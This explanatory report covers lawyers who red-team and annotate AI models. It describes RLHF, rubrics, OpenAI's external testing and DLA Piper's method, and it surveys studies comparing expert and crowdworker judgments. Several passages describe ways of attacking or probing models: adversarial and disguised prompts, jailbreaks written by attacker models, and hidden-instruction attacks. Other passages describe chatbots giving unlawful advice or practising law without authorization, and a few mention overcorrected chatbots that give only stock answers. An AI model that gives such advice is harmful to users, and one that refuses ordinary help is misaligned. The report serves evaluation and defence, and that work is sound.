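# Lawyers and legal specialists as red-teamers and preference annotators for AI models

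## What do lawyers do when they test or annotate an AI model?

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay lawyers to look for legal failures in the models, write and grade legal answers, and choose between competing answers. The companies use the resulting data to test and train the models, which answer legal questions and draft legal documents for lawyers and for people who cannot afford a lawyer. Some developers hire lawyers directly, while others go through intermediaries such as Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals for AI laboratories.

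*Red-teaming* means probing an AI system to find harmful or faulty behaviour before others do. The term goes back to Cold War exercises in which a "red team" played the enemy. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI red team searches for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse.

*Annotation* means attaching a label, score, choice or comment to a text so that developers can use it to test or train a model. Some annotators are *crowdworkers*, paid online workers who need no legal training. A *legal expert* has legal training, but the term covers people with very different levels of experience. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests how well language models assess compliance with AI regulation, and its six legal experts were two qualified attorneys, three law school graduates and a law student. When several annotators mark the same texts, researchers can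 calculate *inter-rater agreement*, which measures how closely their independent labels or scores match, often with a correction for chance. An annotator can also be an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades or compares the outputs of models.

### How a choice between two answers changes a model

Suppose a developer wants a model to give better answers about employment law. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a lawyer picks the better one. This choice is a *preference judgment*. The developer collects many of these judgments and uses them in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks the procedure into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, train a reward model on people's preferences, and use the reward model to adjust the language model.

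A *reward model* takes a question and an answer and returns a numerical score. Training raises the score for answers that people chose and lowers it for answers they rejected, usually using a statistical formula for paired comparisons called the Bradley-Terry model. After enough examples, the reward model can also score answers that no person has read. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the language model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as making preferred answers more probable and disfavoured answers less probable.

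Lawyers take no part in that last step, so any habit in their choices can spread to answers they never saw. If they tended to pick the longer text, the reward model will probably score long texts highly, and the trained model will write long answers whether or not the length makes them better.

Developers can also train a model using a *rubric*, a list of criteria, each worth points, for scoring answers. An LLM judge can apply the rubric to new answers, and the points then serve as the reward. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant kinds of feedback for training models in fields where no program can check the answer. Much legal work is in such fields. For example, the outcome of a case doesn't reliably show whether a brief was good, because a strong brief may lose on bad facts.

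### The four jobs

Lawyers who test or annotate AI models write adversarial prompts, label outputs for legal risk, choose between answers, and write or apply rubrics. One contract often combines several of these tasks. For example, Mercor's *Legal Expert* listing for an "evaluation specialist" covers writing realistic prompts, identifying fabricated claims, and scoring and ranking the answers.

An adversarial prompt is a message that someone writes to make a model fail, but it need not look like an attack. DLA Piper, a law firm that sells legal red-teaming, argued in 2024 that ordinary users are far more likely than in cybersecurity to set off harmful responses while using a system as intended. So a lawyer may write what a worried client would write and leave out an awkward fact. Mercor's *Explore open AI roles for lawyers* describes building scenarios with incomplete facts, unsettled regulatory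 guidance or several defensible readings of the law. General red-teaming covers some of the same ground without lawyers. Handshake's *AI Red Teamer (LLM Generalist)* (2026), a contract role with another recruiter, includes regulatory compliance among its risk categories but lists legal expertise only as a bonus. OpenAI, which recruits outside testers through its Red Teaming Network, has named law and medicine as fields where testers need specialist knowledge. Its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) also cautions that red-teaming alone does not measure how likely a harmful output is. Red-teaming produces examples that experts can label and developers can keep as a "golden set" for testing later models.

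Labelling for legal risk means reading an output and recording whether it breaks a law, helps someone break one or exposes someone to liability. In *Fit for Deployment?*, Effoduh describes a red-teaming exercise he joined as a law professor in 2023. When the model made false statements about a living person, he thought of defamation. When the team extracted what looked like training data, he thought of the European right to erasure. Without a lawyer in the room, he writes, the team might have filed both as "problematic outputs". This is one participant's recollection, in an essay urging developers to hire more lawyers, but it shows that a legal label identifies a specific wrong, with its own conditions and remedies. The *AIReg-Bench* annotators worked more formally, scoring each sample separately for compliance and plausibility and writing out their reasons.

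Choosing between answers takes less writing. In Mercor's employment-law project, *Legal Expert (Train AI Models Part Time!)*, lawyers compare two answers to the same prompt for correctness, accuracy and "client-readiness". Mercor's *Legal Expert* listing for "Project Donna" describes a more elaborate study. A specialist in export controls, for example, reads an invented legal matter and its documents, then six AI-written work products labelled A to F. The specialist makes five comparisons, all against the same comparator, and gives a short reason for each. Reviewers do not know which system wrote which text, and they may not use outside AI tools.

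Rubrics break the judgment into parts. Yang and colleagues took their tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey compiled. The BigLaw Bench rubrics award points for structure, style and substance and deduct points for invented or irrelevant material. Legal experts wrote the criteria, and other experts reviewed them. Lawyers often also write an ideal answer, which recruiters call a "golden" response. In its *Legal Expert* listing on regulation, Mercor seeks compliance attorneys to do both kinds of work. They invent scenarios about matters such as sanctions screening, write the golden responses and grade a model's attempts against structured rubrics.

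The most concrete task in these advertisements is checking authority, meaning the cases and statutes on which a legal argument rests. For Mercor's *Law Expert* role, legal researchers verify that the sources a model cites are accurate, current and still "good law", which roughly means that no later court or legislature has undone them. They work in Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and validate citations with its KeyCite tool. Because a real case can still be the wrong one to cite, they also look for misstated holdings (what a court actually decided), controlling precedent that the model missed, and confusion between binding authority, which a court must follow, and persuasive authority, which it need not. For its *Legal Expert (J.D./LL.B.)* role, where projects have paid $100 to $150 an hour, Mercor also wants lawyers to flag answers that state the law correctly "and would still lose",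 because of the court, the standard of review or the facts. Recognizing such answers takes courtroom experience, unlike catching an invented case, which a careful layperson can do with a search engine.

Developers that hire lawyers directly want similar work done. xAI's *Corporate Law & Securities Expert* (2026) was a job opening for lawyers to label and curate material on securities filings and merger agreements. Nearly all of these tasks concern whether a model does good legal work rather than whether its output is itself lawful.

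### Legal risk and legal quality

*Legal risk* is the chance that an output breaks the law, helps someone break it, or exposes a user or provider to liability. *Legal quality* is how good the output is as legal work, meaning whether it is correct, complete, well reasoned and fit for the client's situation. Poor quality often creates risk, since a person who follows wrong advice may end up in court. But a correct output can also carry legal risk. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) warns of "accurate yet unlawful outputs".

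The clearest source of such outputs is the ban on *unauthorized practice of law*, which means giving legal advice or services that a jurisdiction reserves for licensed lawyers. In the United States, anyone may generally explain what the law is, but only a licensed lawyer may apply it to a particular person's situation. That application is most of what makes legal work good, so as a chatbot tailors its answer more closely to the user, the answer may become more useful but also gets closer to work reserved for lawyers.

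In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models using 65 court decisions about nonlawyers who had engaged in the unauthorized practice of law. They turned each decision into a three-message conversation with a chatbot and ran it through every model. An LLM judge labelled each response using criteria the researchers had drawn from the court's reasoning. When the prompt included the user's location, which a lawyer needs to answer well, 21 of the 23 models gave legal advice more often, by a median of 4.4 percentage points. The researchers also asked four attorneys to review ten conversations each and judge separately whether the researchers had applied the unauthorized-practice criteria correctly, whether the chatbot had the law right, and whether the service met professional standards.

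Escher and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2023 principles for its Claude models favoured the response that least resembled specific legal advice, while the 2026 version compares Claude to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. It is unsettled whether a chatbot can practise law at all, and OpenAI, in a suit brought by the insurer Nippon Life, argues that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person. An annotator who labels a chatbot's answer "unauthorized practice" is therefore flagging a risk that a court may or may not confirm.

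A well-written clause can still carry serious legal risk. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four lightweight models draft nearly 9,000 contract clauses, each scored on nine dimensions from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or very likely to end in litigation). Each clause's overall grade was its worst score. A clause with eight 1s and a single 5 averages about 1.4, but it gets a 5 under this rule because a void clause can't be enforced, however well it is written. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote fluent clauses, yet it had the largest share in the two worst grades, 27.9%. These percentages are weaker support than the reasoning behind the rule, because a panel of AI models did the scoring and people reviewed only about a tenth of it.

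### An illustration: may a tenant withhold rent?

The tenant, answers and scores in this example are invented, and the example does not state the law of any real place. A tenant tells a chatbot that her heating has been broken for three weeks and her landlord is ignoring her. She asks whether she may withhold rent, but doesn't say where she lives.

A lawyer working as a red-teamer could have written that message and deliberately left out the state. He then asks how much rent she may withhold and whether the chatbot will write the letter to her landlord. Each request moves the model from general information towards advice. He also saves two facts for later: the tenant has complained only by telephone, and an eviction notice came four days ago. He records the messages and replies and notes the failure, for instance that the model never asked about court papers, so the tenant could miss the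 deadline for answering them while waiting for a plumber.

The model might give either of two replies to the first message. In answer A, it tells her that she may stop paying until the landlord repairs the heating, and supplies a letter. In answer B, it explains that the rule depends on the state and that tenants who stop paying can face eviction. It then asks where she lives, whether she has complained in writing and whether she has received any court papers.

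For answer A, a lawyer labelling legal risk might record "unauthorized practice: likely" and "danger to user: high", with "state unknown" as part of the reason. He needs both labels because the provider may face a claim over unauthorized practice, while the tenant may lose her home. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) applies a real scheme of this sort, with four yes/no criteria, to a question about a landlord who has kept a deposit for three months. The sample answer sets out French procedure, although the question doesn't mention a country. It passes one criterion because it doesn't promise an outcome, and fails another because it recommends a formal letter and a court claim without suggesting that the tenant consult anyone first. Its overall score is 0.5.

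A lawyer making a preference judgment would probably choose B. The legal experts consulted for *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) similarly wanted chatbots to help people find the right questions rather than give definitive judgments. But the lawyer's choice records only a preference for B over A. Unless the lawyer adds a reason, nobody can tell whether the choice was based on risk, legal accuracy or tone.

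A rubric keeps the reasons apart:

| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the right to withhold rent depends on the state | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Asks whether she has complained in writing | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Asks about an eviction notice or court papers | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Mentions that such papers carry a deadline | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains that not paying can lead to eviction | +2 | 0 | +2 |
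| Recommends withholding before knowing the state | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **11 at most** | **−5** | **9** |

Answer B wins here too, but the rubric also exposes the missing deadline, which the bare preference conceals.

If the tenant names her state, the lawyer has to look up its rule and rewrite the rubric. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) includes a state statute that lets a tenant give written notice that the lease will end at least 14 days after the landlord receives the notice, unless the landlord fixes the problem in that time. A model that cited this provision on ending a lease as permission to withhold rent would be citing a real statute for the wrong point, and a reviewer who checked only that the statute exists would miss the error. If the model instead finds the right provision, states the notice period correctly and drafts a sound letter, its quality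 score goes up but its label for unauthorized practice doesn't change.

A crowdworker might also have chosen B, for less money, or might have preferred A, which is short, answers the question and includes a letter. Before paying for lawyers, a developer needs to know whether legal experts judge differently from people without legal training, what they catch that others miss, and whether the difference is worth the price.

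## How have developers and law firms used lawyers to test models?

OpenAI has used lawyers to test its models since at least 2022, and the law firm DLA Piper has tested its clients' chatbots since at least 2024. OpenAI has published its testers' fields of expertise and a general description of how it organizes the testing, and DLA Piper has published a testing method. Neither has published much about what the lawyers found.

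### Lawyers among OpenAI's outside testers

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model, and engaged more than 50 of them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, lists law among their fields. The company chose fields where earlier models had shown risks or where it saw growing interest from users. It acknowledged that its testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably influenced how they interpreted risks. This bias is more serious for law than for chemistry because legal rules, such as those on evicting a tenant, vary from country to country.

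Lawyers were among the testers who spoke to the *Financial Times*. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, reported that each tester spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months and that most interviewees earned about $100 an hour. At that rate, a tester's total pay was between $1,000 and $4,000. The recruiter Mercor has since paid lawyers on some projects within a range that starts at $100 an hour.

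One member of the GPT-4 red team was Boru Gollo, a lawyer at the firm TripleOKlaw in Nairobi and the only African tester. He told Murgia that the model gave biased answers when he asked about particular groups, and that at one point it "acted like a white person talking to me". Another tester with legal training was Noam Kolt, now a law professor in Jerusalem. According to his Hebrew University faculty profile, he practised international and corporate law before starting his doctorate, and joined the red team during his doctoral studies.

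Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, reported that OpenAI brought in legal experts to stop ChatGPT giving bad legal advice. But OpenAI's usage policies at the time prohibited using its models to offer legal advice, so even good advice could breach them.

Murgia reported that OpenAI used the red team's findings to retrain GPT-4 before launch, but it is unclear how much the lawyers' work changed the model. OpenAI's system card describes the legal work in far less detail than some other findings, such as the cybersecurity experts' finding that GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities but performed poorly at building attacks on them.

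In 2023 OpenAI made its recruitment of red-teamers more permanent with an open call for its Red Teaming Network. It listed 26 fields of interest, including law, healthcare and child safety. Applicants didn't need experience with AI, but OpenAI wanted expertise in a relevant field, varied backgrounds and no conflicts of interest. The last criterion may have ruled out some practising lawyers, since large firms often represent technology companies or the people suing them.

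Members could contribute as little as five hours a year, and OpenAI would choose people for each project, so not everyone would see every model. It promised to pay for project work but gave no rate. Members worked under non-disclosure agreements, and their work could remain confidential indefinitely, although OpenAI pointed out that it had published many earlier findings in system cards and blog posts. Five hours is probably enough for a lawyer to try a few dozen conversations and write up the worst, but it would not be enough to cover employment law in even a handful of American states.

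### From a tester's report to an automated test

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI organizes a round of testing, or "campaign". Staff decide which risks to examine and who could examine them. They choose which version of the model to test, then write instructions and provide an interface for the testers. Afterward, staff sort the results and turn some of them into repeatable automated tests.

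How useful a lawyer's findings are depends on which version of the model the lawyer tests. An early model without safety training may draft a threatening letter to a tenant that the released model would refuse to write, so the finding may be obsolete before launch. Testing the released product shows what users get, but they are already exposed to any problems the lawyer finds. OpenAI has used testers at both stages.

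Testers usually record the prompt, the output, the type of risk and its severity, with their reasons for the severity rating. OpenAI's staff then check whether an existing policy covers the example. If none does, they decide whether to write a new policy or change how they want the model to behave. A lawyer can therefore report that an answer would be unlawful in Germany, but OpenAI decides whether to treat it as a failure. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable.

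Developers can use a model to expand a small set of human-written prompts into a large test. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate more prompts like those red-teamers had written. A classifier, also built on GPT-4, then checked whether the system refused requests that broke the rules or rewrote them sufficiently. The same procedure would work for legal prompts if the classifier could recognize a legal failure.

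Ahmad and colleagues offer little support for OpenAI's view that testing a model on law requires outside specialists. They cite an academic study of false legal statements language models produce, and their example from OpenAI's own work is about scientists who tested its o1 models on biology experiments.

In an appendix, Ahmad and colleagues suggest questions for testers in each field. For law, they ask what the model can and cannot do in legal settings, how its limitations affect risk, whether its overconfidence has changed, and whether it invents more material, particularly citations. The questions for medicine are almost identical. A lawyer who followed this list would look mainly for poor legal work and might never test for defamation or unauthorized practice. But Ahmad and colleagues offer the questions as examples and want testers to help shape them.

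### What the safety reports disclose

More than 100 outside red-teamers tested GPT-4o, released in 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. A footnote lists law among the fields in which they reported expertise, though one lawyer would have been enough for law to be included. The fields appear in the same order as in the 2023 call for applicants, so the footnote may reflect the network's application categories more than the make-up of this team.

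OpenAI disclosed roughly how many outsiders tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that some had legal expertise. It did not disclose how many were lawyers, what legal prompts they wrote, how often the models failed, or whether a legal finding delayed or changed a release.

Non-disclosure agreements make it harder for testers to describe their work publicly. For Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, a reporter spoke to four people who had tested OpenAI's models, and two of them asked for anonymity because of their agreements. One described testing five or six versions of GPT-4o over three months. Most thought OpenAI had listened and fixed the problems they raised. This is some evidence that outside testing changes models, but the article doesn't identify any of the four as a lawyer.

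Sherwood News also found that OpenAI's disclosures had become less detailed with its two latest releases. The company had started to organize these disclosures around four catastrophic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models acting autonomously. Most legal failures fit none of these categories. For example, a chatbot that makes a tenant miss a court deadline does serious harm, but only to that tenant's household.

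OpenAI's later *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes automated tests of whether the model complies with requests for prohibited content, including "regulated advice" such as medical or legal advice. The model seems to fail such a test by answering, even if the answer is accurate. OpenAI also tested whether the model refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and it takes a lawyer to decide where harmless legal information ends and regulated advice begins.

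By 2026, AI systems were writing much of the material used to attack models in tests. For one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals) covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI still used requests from human red-teamers in other tests, and it worked with the outside company Gray Swan on attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads.

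Anthropic's reports from the same year also name outside testers. Its June card for Claude Mythos 5 cites the evaluation organization METR on whether the model could automate AI research. In July, Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Claude Opus 5's cyberattack skills. Both organizations specialize in dangers that could harm very large numbers of people, and neither is a legal body.

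The public hears more about how well the models do legal work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Harvey announced that the model had set records on its Legal Agent Benchmark and on BigLaw Bench, according to *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 launch*. A law firm can use such scores to choose software, but they are little help in predicting whether the model will defame someone or help an employer discriminate.

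No major rule or code seems to have pushed developers to put lawyers on their red teams. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but the clause requiring this doesn't mention legal expertise. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps developers comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter covers risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, so evaluators mainly need to understand those risks.

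The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends in voluntary guidance that red teams have domain expertise and understand the social and cultural setting in which people will use a system. DLA Piper quotes this passage in support of its own service, but a hospital could follow the recommendation by hiring doctors rather than lawyers.

### What counts as red-teaming?

The record is also hard to interpret because developers use "red-teaming" for very different activities. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its 2023 call that people had used the term for open-ended exploration of what a model can do, stress tests of safeguards, automated attacks by other models, and advice on how serious a known weakness is. It said it was working towards clearer terms, as the safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf had advised, partly to avoid "false assurances". For simplicity, it continued to use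 "red-teaming" for all of these activities.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined published exercises and found that they differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in the system tested, the people and resources involved, and the decisions that followed. They warned that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every AI risk verges on "security theater". Ahmad and colleagues cite their paper and agree that red-teaming is no panacea. They add that findings go out of date as developers change their models, and that testers need more knowledge to judge the outputs of more capable models. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, still treats how and when to red-team, and who should take part, as open questions.

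Because of this vagueness, a company that says lawyers red-teamed its chatbot might mean that one professor tried a prototype for an afternoon, or that a team of specialists spent weeks on the finished product. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know which version the lawyers tested, under which countries' laws, how many times they tried, and what they counted as a failure.

### What a lawyer adds to the team

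Effoduh, a law professor at Toronto Metropolitan University and doctoral candidate at Osgoode Hall Law School, tested a model with security researchers, ethicists and engineers. When the model failed, he thought of defamation and data protection. His essay explains how a lawyer would sort such failures, but it doesn't name the developer or count them, so it can't show that a team with a lawyer finds more failures.

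Effoduh's main argument is that lawyers can distinguish merely objectionable conduct from actionable conduct, for which someone could sue or a regulator could bring a case. What is actionable depends on the country. He points out that Germany, the United States, Singapore and India define unlawful hate speech differently, so the same output can be lawful in one country and prohibited in another.

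He also argues that litigation trains people for red-teaming, because opposing lawyers look for gaps in each other's evidence. That is plausible but untested, and a security researcher could make the same case for hacking. He acknowledges that testers can't foresee every use of a model and that engineers can't always fix what the testers find.

### How DLA Piper tests a chatbot against the law

DLA Piper offers this approach as a service. *Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes the firm's method and carries the notice "Attorney Advertising".

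The lawyers start by choosing the laws that apply to the product. For an assistant on a consumer goods website, they would include consumer protection and product liability but mostly leave out the rules for banks and insurers. Attorneys who specialize in the relevant areas of law then list the risks in each.

To test for a risk, testers need to know what breaking the law would look like in a chatbot's answer. For example, New York City forbids landlords to discriminate against tenants because of a lawful source of income, which includes rental assistance. A chatbot therefore fails if it tells a landlord he may turn away tenants who receive that assistance. In a case that Blair and colleagues mention, the city's own chatbot for businesses gave that answer when a user asked whether landlords had to accept such tenants.

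Next, the attorneys write prompts that might produce the failure. Blair and colleagues compare this to a deposition, in which a lawyer questions a witness under oath before trial and often asks the same thing in several ways. To test the New York rule, a lawyer might ask the question directly, then pose as a landlord who prefers "tenants with jobs", then ask the chatbot to write the advertisement. In their prompts, the lawyers imitate both people trying to defeat the safeguards and customers who mean no harm.

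The attorneys grade each answer from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (critical risk) and write down their reasons. They grade against the law, which DLA Piper calls its "ground truth". This works well for the New York rule, which is clear, but less well where courts disagree or haven't ruled. Blair and colleagues also define only the two ends of the scale, so another firm would have to guess what separates a 3 from a 4.

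A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so a few good answers are weak evidence that it is reliable. If it gives an unlawful answer once in 50 attempts, a lawyer who asks ten times has about an 82% chance of not seeing one. DLA Piper therefore has another AI model write thousands of variations on the prompts that worked, along with new prompts based on the list of risks. A separate model, which the firm trained on the attorneys' grades and explanations, scores the answers. Attorneys check a sample, and if their scores differ from the model's, the team revises the scoring instructions and prompts. Blair and colleagues don't report how often the scores differed.

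Finally, the team reports the riskiest answers to the developer or to the company using the chatbot, which can add safeguards. The lawyers can then repeat the tests to see whether the safeguards work.

Blair and colleagues contrast their legal categories with the broader labels common in AI safety. The questions in the last column below are examples based on general principles of American law.

| Common safety label | Legal category | What a lawyer might ask |
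|---|---|---|
| Lack of transparency | Unfair or deceptive conduct | Would the answer mislead a reasonable customer about something important? |
| Unsafe or inaccurate output | Negligence or product liability | Did the company owe this user care, and did the answer cause an injury or loss? |
| Toxicity or bias | Infliction of distress, or unlawful discrimination | Was the conduct extreme enough for a claim? Did someone lose a job, home or loan because of a protected characteristic? |

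The last row shows why the categories matter. A recruitment chatbot that politely steers applicants over 60 away from a job may be discriminating unlawfully, but a filter for toxic language would miss this if the chatbot used no offensive words. The same filter would catch a crude joke about older people, even though the joke alone may not break any law. Blair and colleagues accept that companies will also want to prevent some toxic outputs that are legal, so they present the legal categories as an addition to the usual ones.

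### What the firm reports from its clients

By June 2024, DLA Piper had used the method, or was using it, for four global brands. A year later, the firm said the systems it had tested included a shopping assistant, chatbots for patients and physicians, and one organization's internal assistant. It reported that some systems frequently produced potentially unlawful answers in ordinary use, without adversarial prompting.

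The firm found that replacing one of the models inside a larger product, such as the one that writes summaries, sometimes weakened safeguards that the engineers believed they hadn't touched. A slight change in how a chatbot frames information could turn a general statement into something that a regulator might treat as medical advice. Companies could also overcorrect, leaving a chatbot that gave little except stock answers. These observations are credible and useful to anyone planning a test, but the firm gives no failure rates, so readers can't tell what it means by "frequently".

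The firm also concluded that its attorneys were better than its automated tools at finding subtle legal risks, because they wrote more realistic prompts and changed tactics in response to the answers. The firm sells attorneys' time, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it published no data from the comparison. But it admitted that no human team can try every combination of user, prompt and system settings. It was building AI agents to extend its attorneys' work, and had partnered with the data company Scale AI to combine legal and technical testing. The finding dates from mid-2025, and AI attackers have improved greatly since then.

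Blair and colleagues argue that hiring an outside law firm gives a company a third-party evaluation. The firm is separate from the engineers who built the product, but the client pays for the work and decides what to do with the results, and the firm's lawyers owe the client loyalty and confidentiality. An evaluator that answered to a regulator or the public would have different duties.

### Legal privilege and unpublished results

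A company that has lawyers run its tests may also be able to keep the results out of court. In the United States, *attorney-client privilege* lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. The *work-product doctrine* protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. DLA Piper doesn't discuss either protection in its two papers, but both protections could matter to a client that expects the tests to reveal problems.

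Suppose a retailer asks a law firm whether its shopping assistant exposes it to consumer protection claims. The lawyers hold 200 conversations with the assistant, grade them and write a memo about the retailer's liability. The memo is probably privileged. The privilege may also extend to a data scientist's explanations of the system, if the lawyers needed them to give their advice.

What the assistant told customers is not privileged. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts. A customer who sues the retailer can't normally demand the memo, but she can question the engineers about how the assistant behaved, ask for ordinary chat logs, or type the same questions into the assistant herself.

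Involving a lawyer doesn't protect work from disclosure if a company would have done it anyway. After a data breach at the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm brought in the security company Mandiant to investigate. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, ruling that it was not protected work product. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar services and had classed the fee as a business expense. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant.

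That ruling is in tension with DLA Piper's advice to clients, which is to test early and regularly, work closely with developers, and budget for testing as part of building the product. The advice is sensible, since late testing leads to rushed and expensive repairs. But the more routine the testing becomes, the more it looks like ordinary quality control, which a court is less likely to protect.

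A company can also lose the protection by using the results. If it publishes the lawyers' memo or gives it to a regulator, it will usually lose attorney-client privilege over the memo and may have to disclose related documents. It normally cannot show a court the favourable results and withhold the rest. Under the Colorado AI Act, as DLA Piper described it in 2025, a company could defend itself by showing that it had discovered a violation through red-teaming and then corrected it. To use this defence, it would have to reveal at least part of its testing.

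The EU's highest court ruled in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that legal privilege does not cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers in the European Commission's competition investigations. A developer whose own legal department runs the tests may therefore have less protection in Europe than one that hires an outside firm.

Privilege belongs to the client, which remains free to publish. But a client that publishes a list of failures helps anyone who wants to sue it and risks exposing the legal advice behind the list, so it has good reason not to. Its lawyers can't publish without its consent. OpenAI restricts testers through non-disclosure agreements, which generally don't prevent a court from ordering a company to produce documents. Under both arrangements, researchers and the public get general lessons from the people who tested commercial systems, and have to look for measured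 failure rates in academic work such as Escher and colleagues' tests for unauthorized practice of law.

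## Do lawyers judge legal material differently from crowdworkers?

When a document plainly answers a question, ten crowdworkers who pool their answers do nearly as well as ten law students. When the wording is vague, lay people often interpret it differently from people with legal training, who also disagree with one another. Most of this evidence comes from studies of website privacy policies, and several of those studies predate ChatGPT. The legally trained readers were mainly students, so the results are only partly useful for deciding whether to hire practising lawyers to work on AI models.

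Privacy policies suit this kind of test because they are legal documents addressed to ordinary people. A policy tells visitors what data a website collects, which other companies receive it and whether they can have it deleted. Companies often write these policies more to satisfy regulators than to inform readers, so a policy can be accurate but still unclear to the people reading it.

### Three groups of readers

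Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues (2015), in *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, gave the same privacy policies to privacy experts, to graduate students of law and public policy, and to crowdworkers who stood in for typical internet users. The policies came from shopping, news and entertainment companies. Everyone answered nine basic questions about how the companies collected, used and kept data.

Privacy experts, graduate students in law or policy, and crowdworkers agreed about some of the statements on collecting and deleting data. They diverged most over whether a company could share data with others. Legal training alone doesn't explain the split, because people within the same group also disagreed, and the experts differed from the students as well as from the crowdworkers. Graduate study apparently wasn't enough to make the students read a policy as a privacy expert does.

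*Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites' Privacy Policies* (Wilson, Schaub and colleagues, 2016) describes this earlier work as a qualitative analysis of six policies. The earlier work is good evidence that such disagreements occur, but six policies are too few to show how common they are.

Sharing is hard to judge partly because the relevant statements may be far apart. For example, a policy might promise never to share personal information with third parties, then say twenty paragraphs later that it gives "trusted partners" whatever they need to improve the service. A hurried reader might see only the promise and answer "no", while a more patient one would find the later statement and answer "yes". A privacy expert may ask whether the partners count as third parties, since the law often treats a contractor that handles data on a company's behalf differently from an outsider that uses the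 data for itself.

### Where crowdworkers agreed

Wilson and colleagues then ran a larger comparison, which they describe most fully in a 2018 article, *Analyzing Privacy Policies at Scale*. Five graduate students with a background in law and public policy each read the policies of 26 news and shopping websites. Ten crowdworkers also read each policy, and 218 took part in all. About three-quarters of the crowdworkers reported no legal training or experience, and only eight had any formal legal training.

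Readers answered nine questions about each of 26 policies, for 234 items. Four questions asked whether the site collected contact, financial, location or health information, four asked whether it shared each of these, and one asked whether users could have their data deleted. Readers chose from a fixed list of answers, which included "unclear" and "not applicable", and usually had to mark the passage that supported their choice.

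The researchers accepted a group's answer only if at least 80% of its members chose it, which meant four of the five students or eight of the ten crowdworkers. The students reached that level on 194 items, which became the answer key. The crowdworkers reached it on 140 of those items and matched the students' answer on 135 of the 140, for an accuracy of 96%. They didn't reach it on the other 54, more than a quarter of the answer key.

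Requiring less agreement among crowdworkers produces more answers but also more mistakes. When the researchers required only 60% agreement, the crowd answered 182 items and matched the students on 92% of them. When they required all ten crowdworkers to agree, the crowd answered 48 items and matched on 98%. The 2016 paper reported accuracy as low as 87%, but the authors found errors in their analysis and published the higher figures in a *Corrigendum for "Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites' Privacy Policies"*.

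Accuracy here means agreement with the students, who may have been wrong about the law. The figure also leaves out the 40 items on which the students fell short of 80%. The table shows, for each group, how many of the 26 policies had no accepted answer.

| Question about the website | Students: no accepted answer | Crowdworkers: no accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Collects contact information | 0 | 1 |
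| Collects financial information | 1 | 9 |
| Collects location | 4 | 12 |
| Collects health information | 0 | 0 |
| Shares contact information | 9 | 4 |
| Shares financial information | 15 | 20 |
| Shares location | 6 | 20 |
| Shares health information | 1 | 2 |
| Deletes data on request | 4 | 11 |
| **All 234 items** | **40** | **79** |

The two groups differed most over sharing location data. The students agreed that 19 of the 26 policies were unclear about this or didn't mention it, but the crowdworkers agreed on that for only four. Both groups found it easy to say that a policy didn't mention health information. It is probably harder to recognize that a policy covers both sharing and location but leaves unclear whether the company shares location data, and lawyers get a lot of practice at noticing what a document leaves open.

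Questions about sharing contact information showed the opposite pattern. The crowdworkers agreed on an answer for 22 policies, always that the site did share it, while the students agreed on only 17. So the students were split on at least five policies where the crowdworkers agreed. The students may have noticed an ambiguity that the crowdworkers missed, or they may have disagreed over details, since the questions also asked about the purpose of the sharing and the user's consent. The 96% figure doesn't measure these disagreements because it excludes every item on which the students were split.

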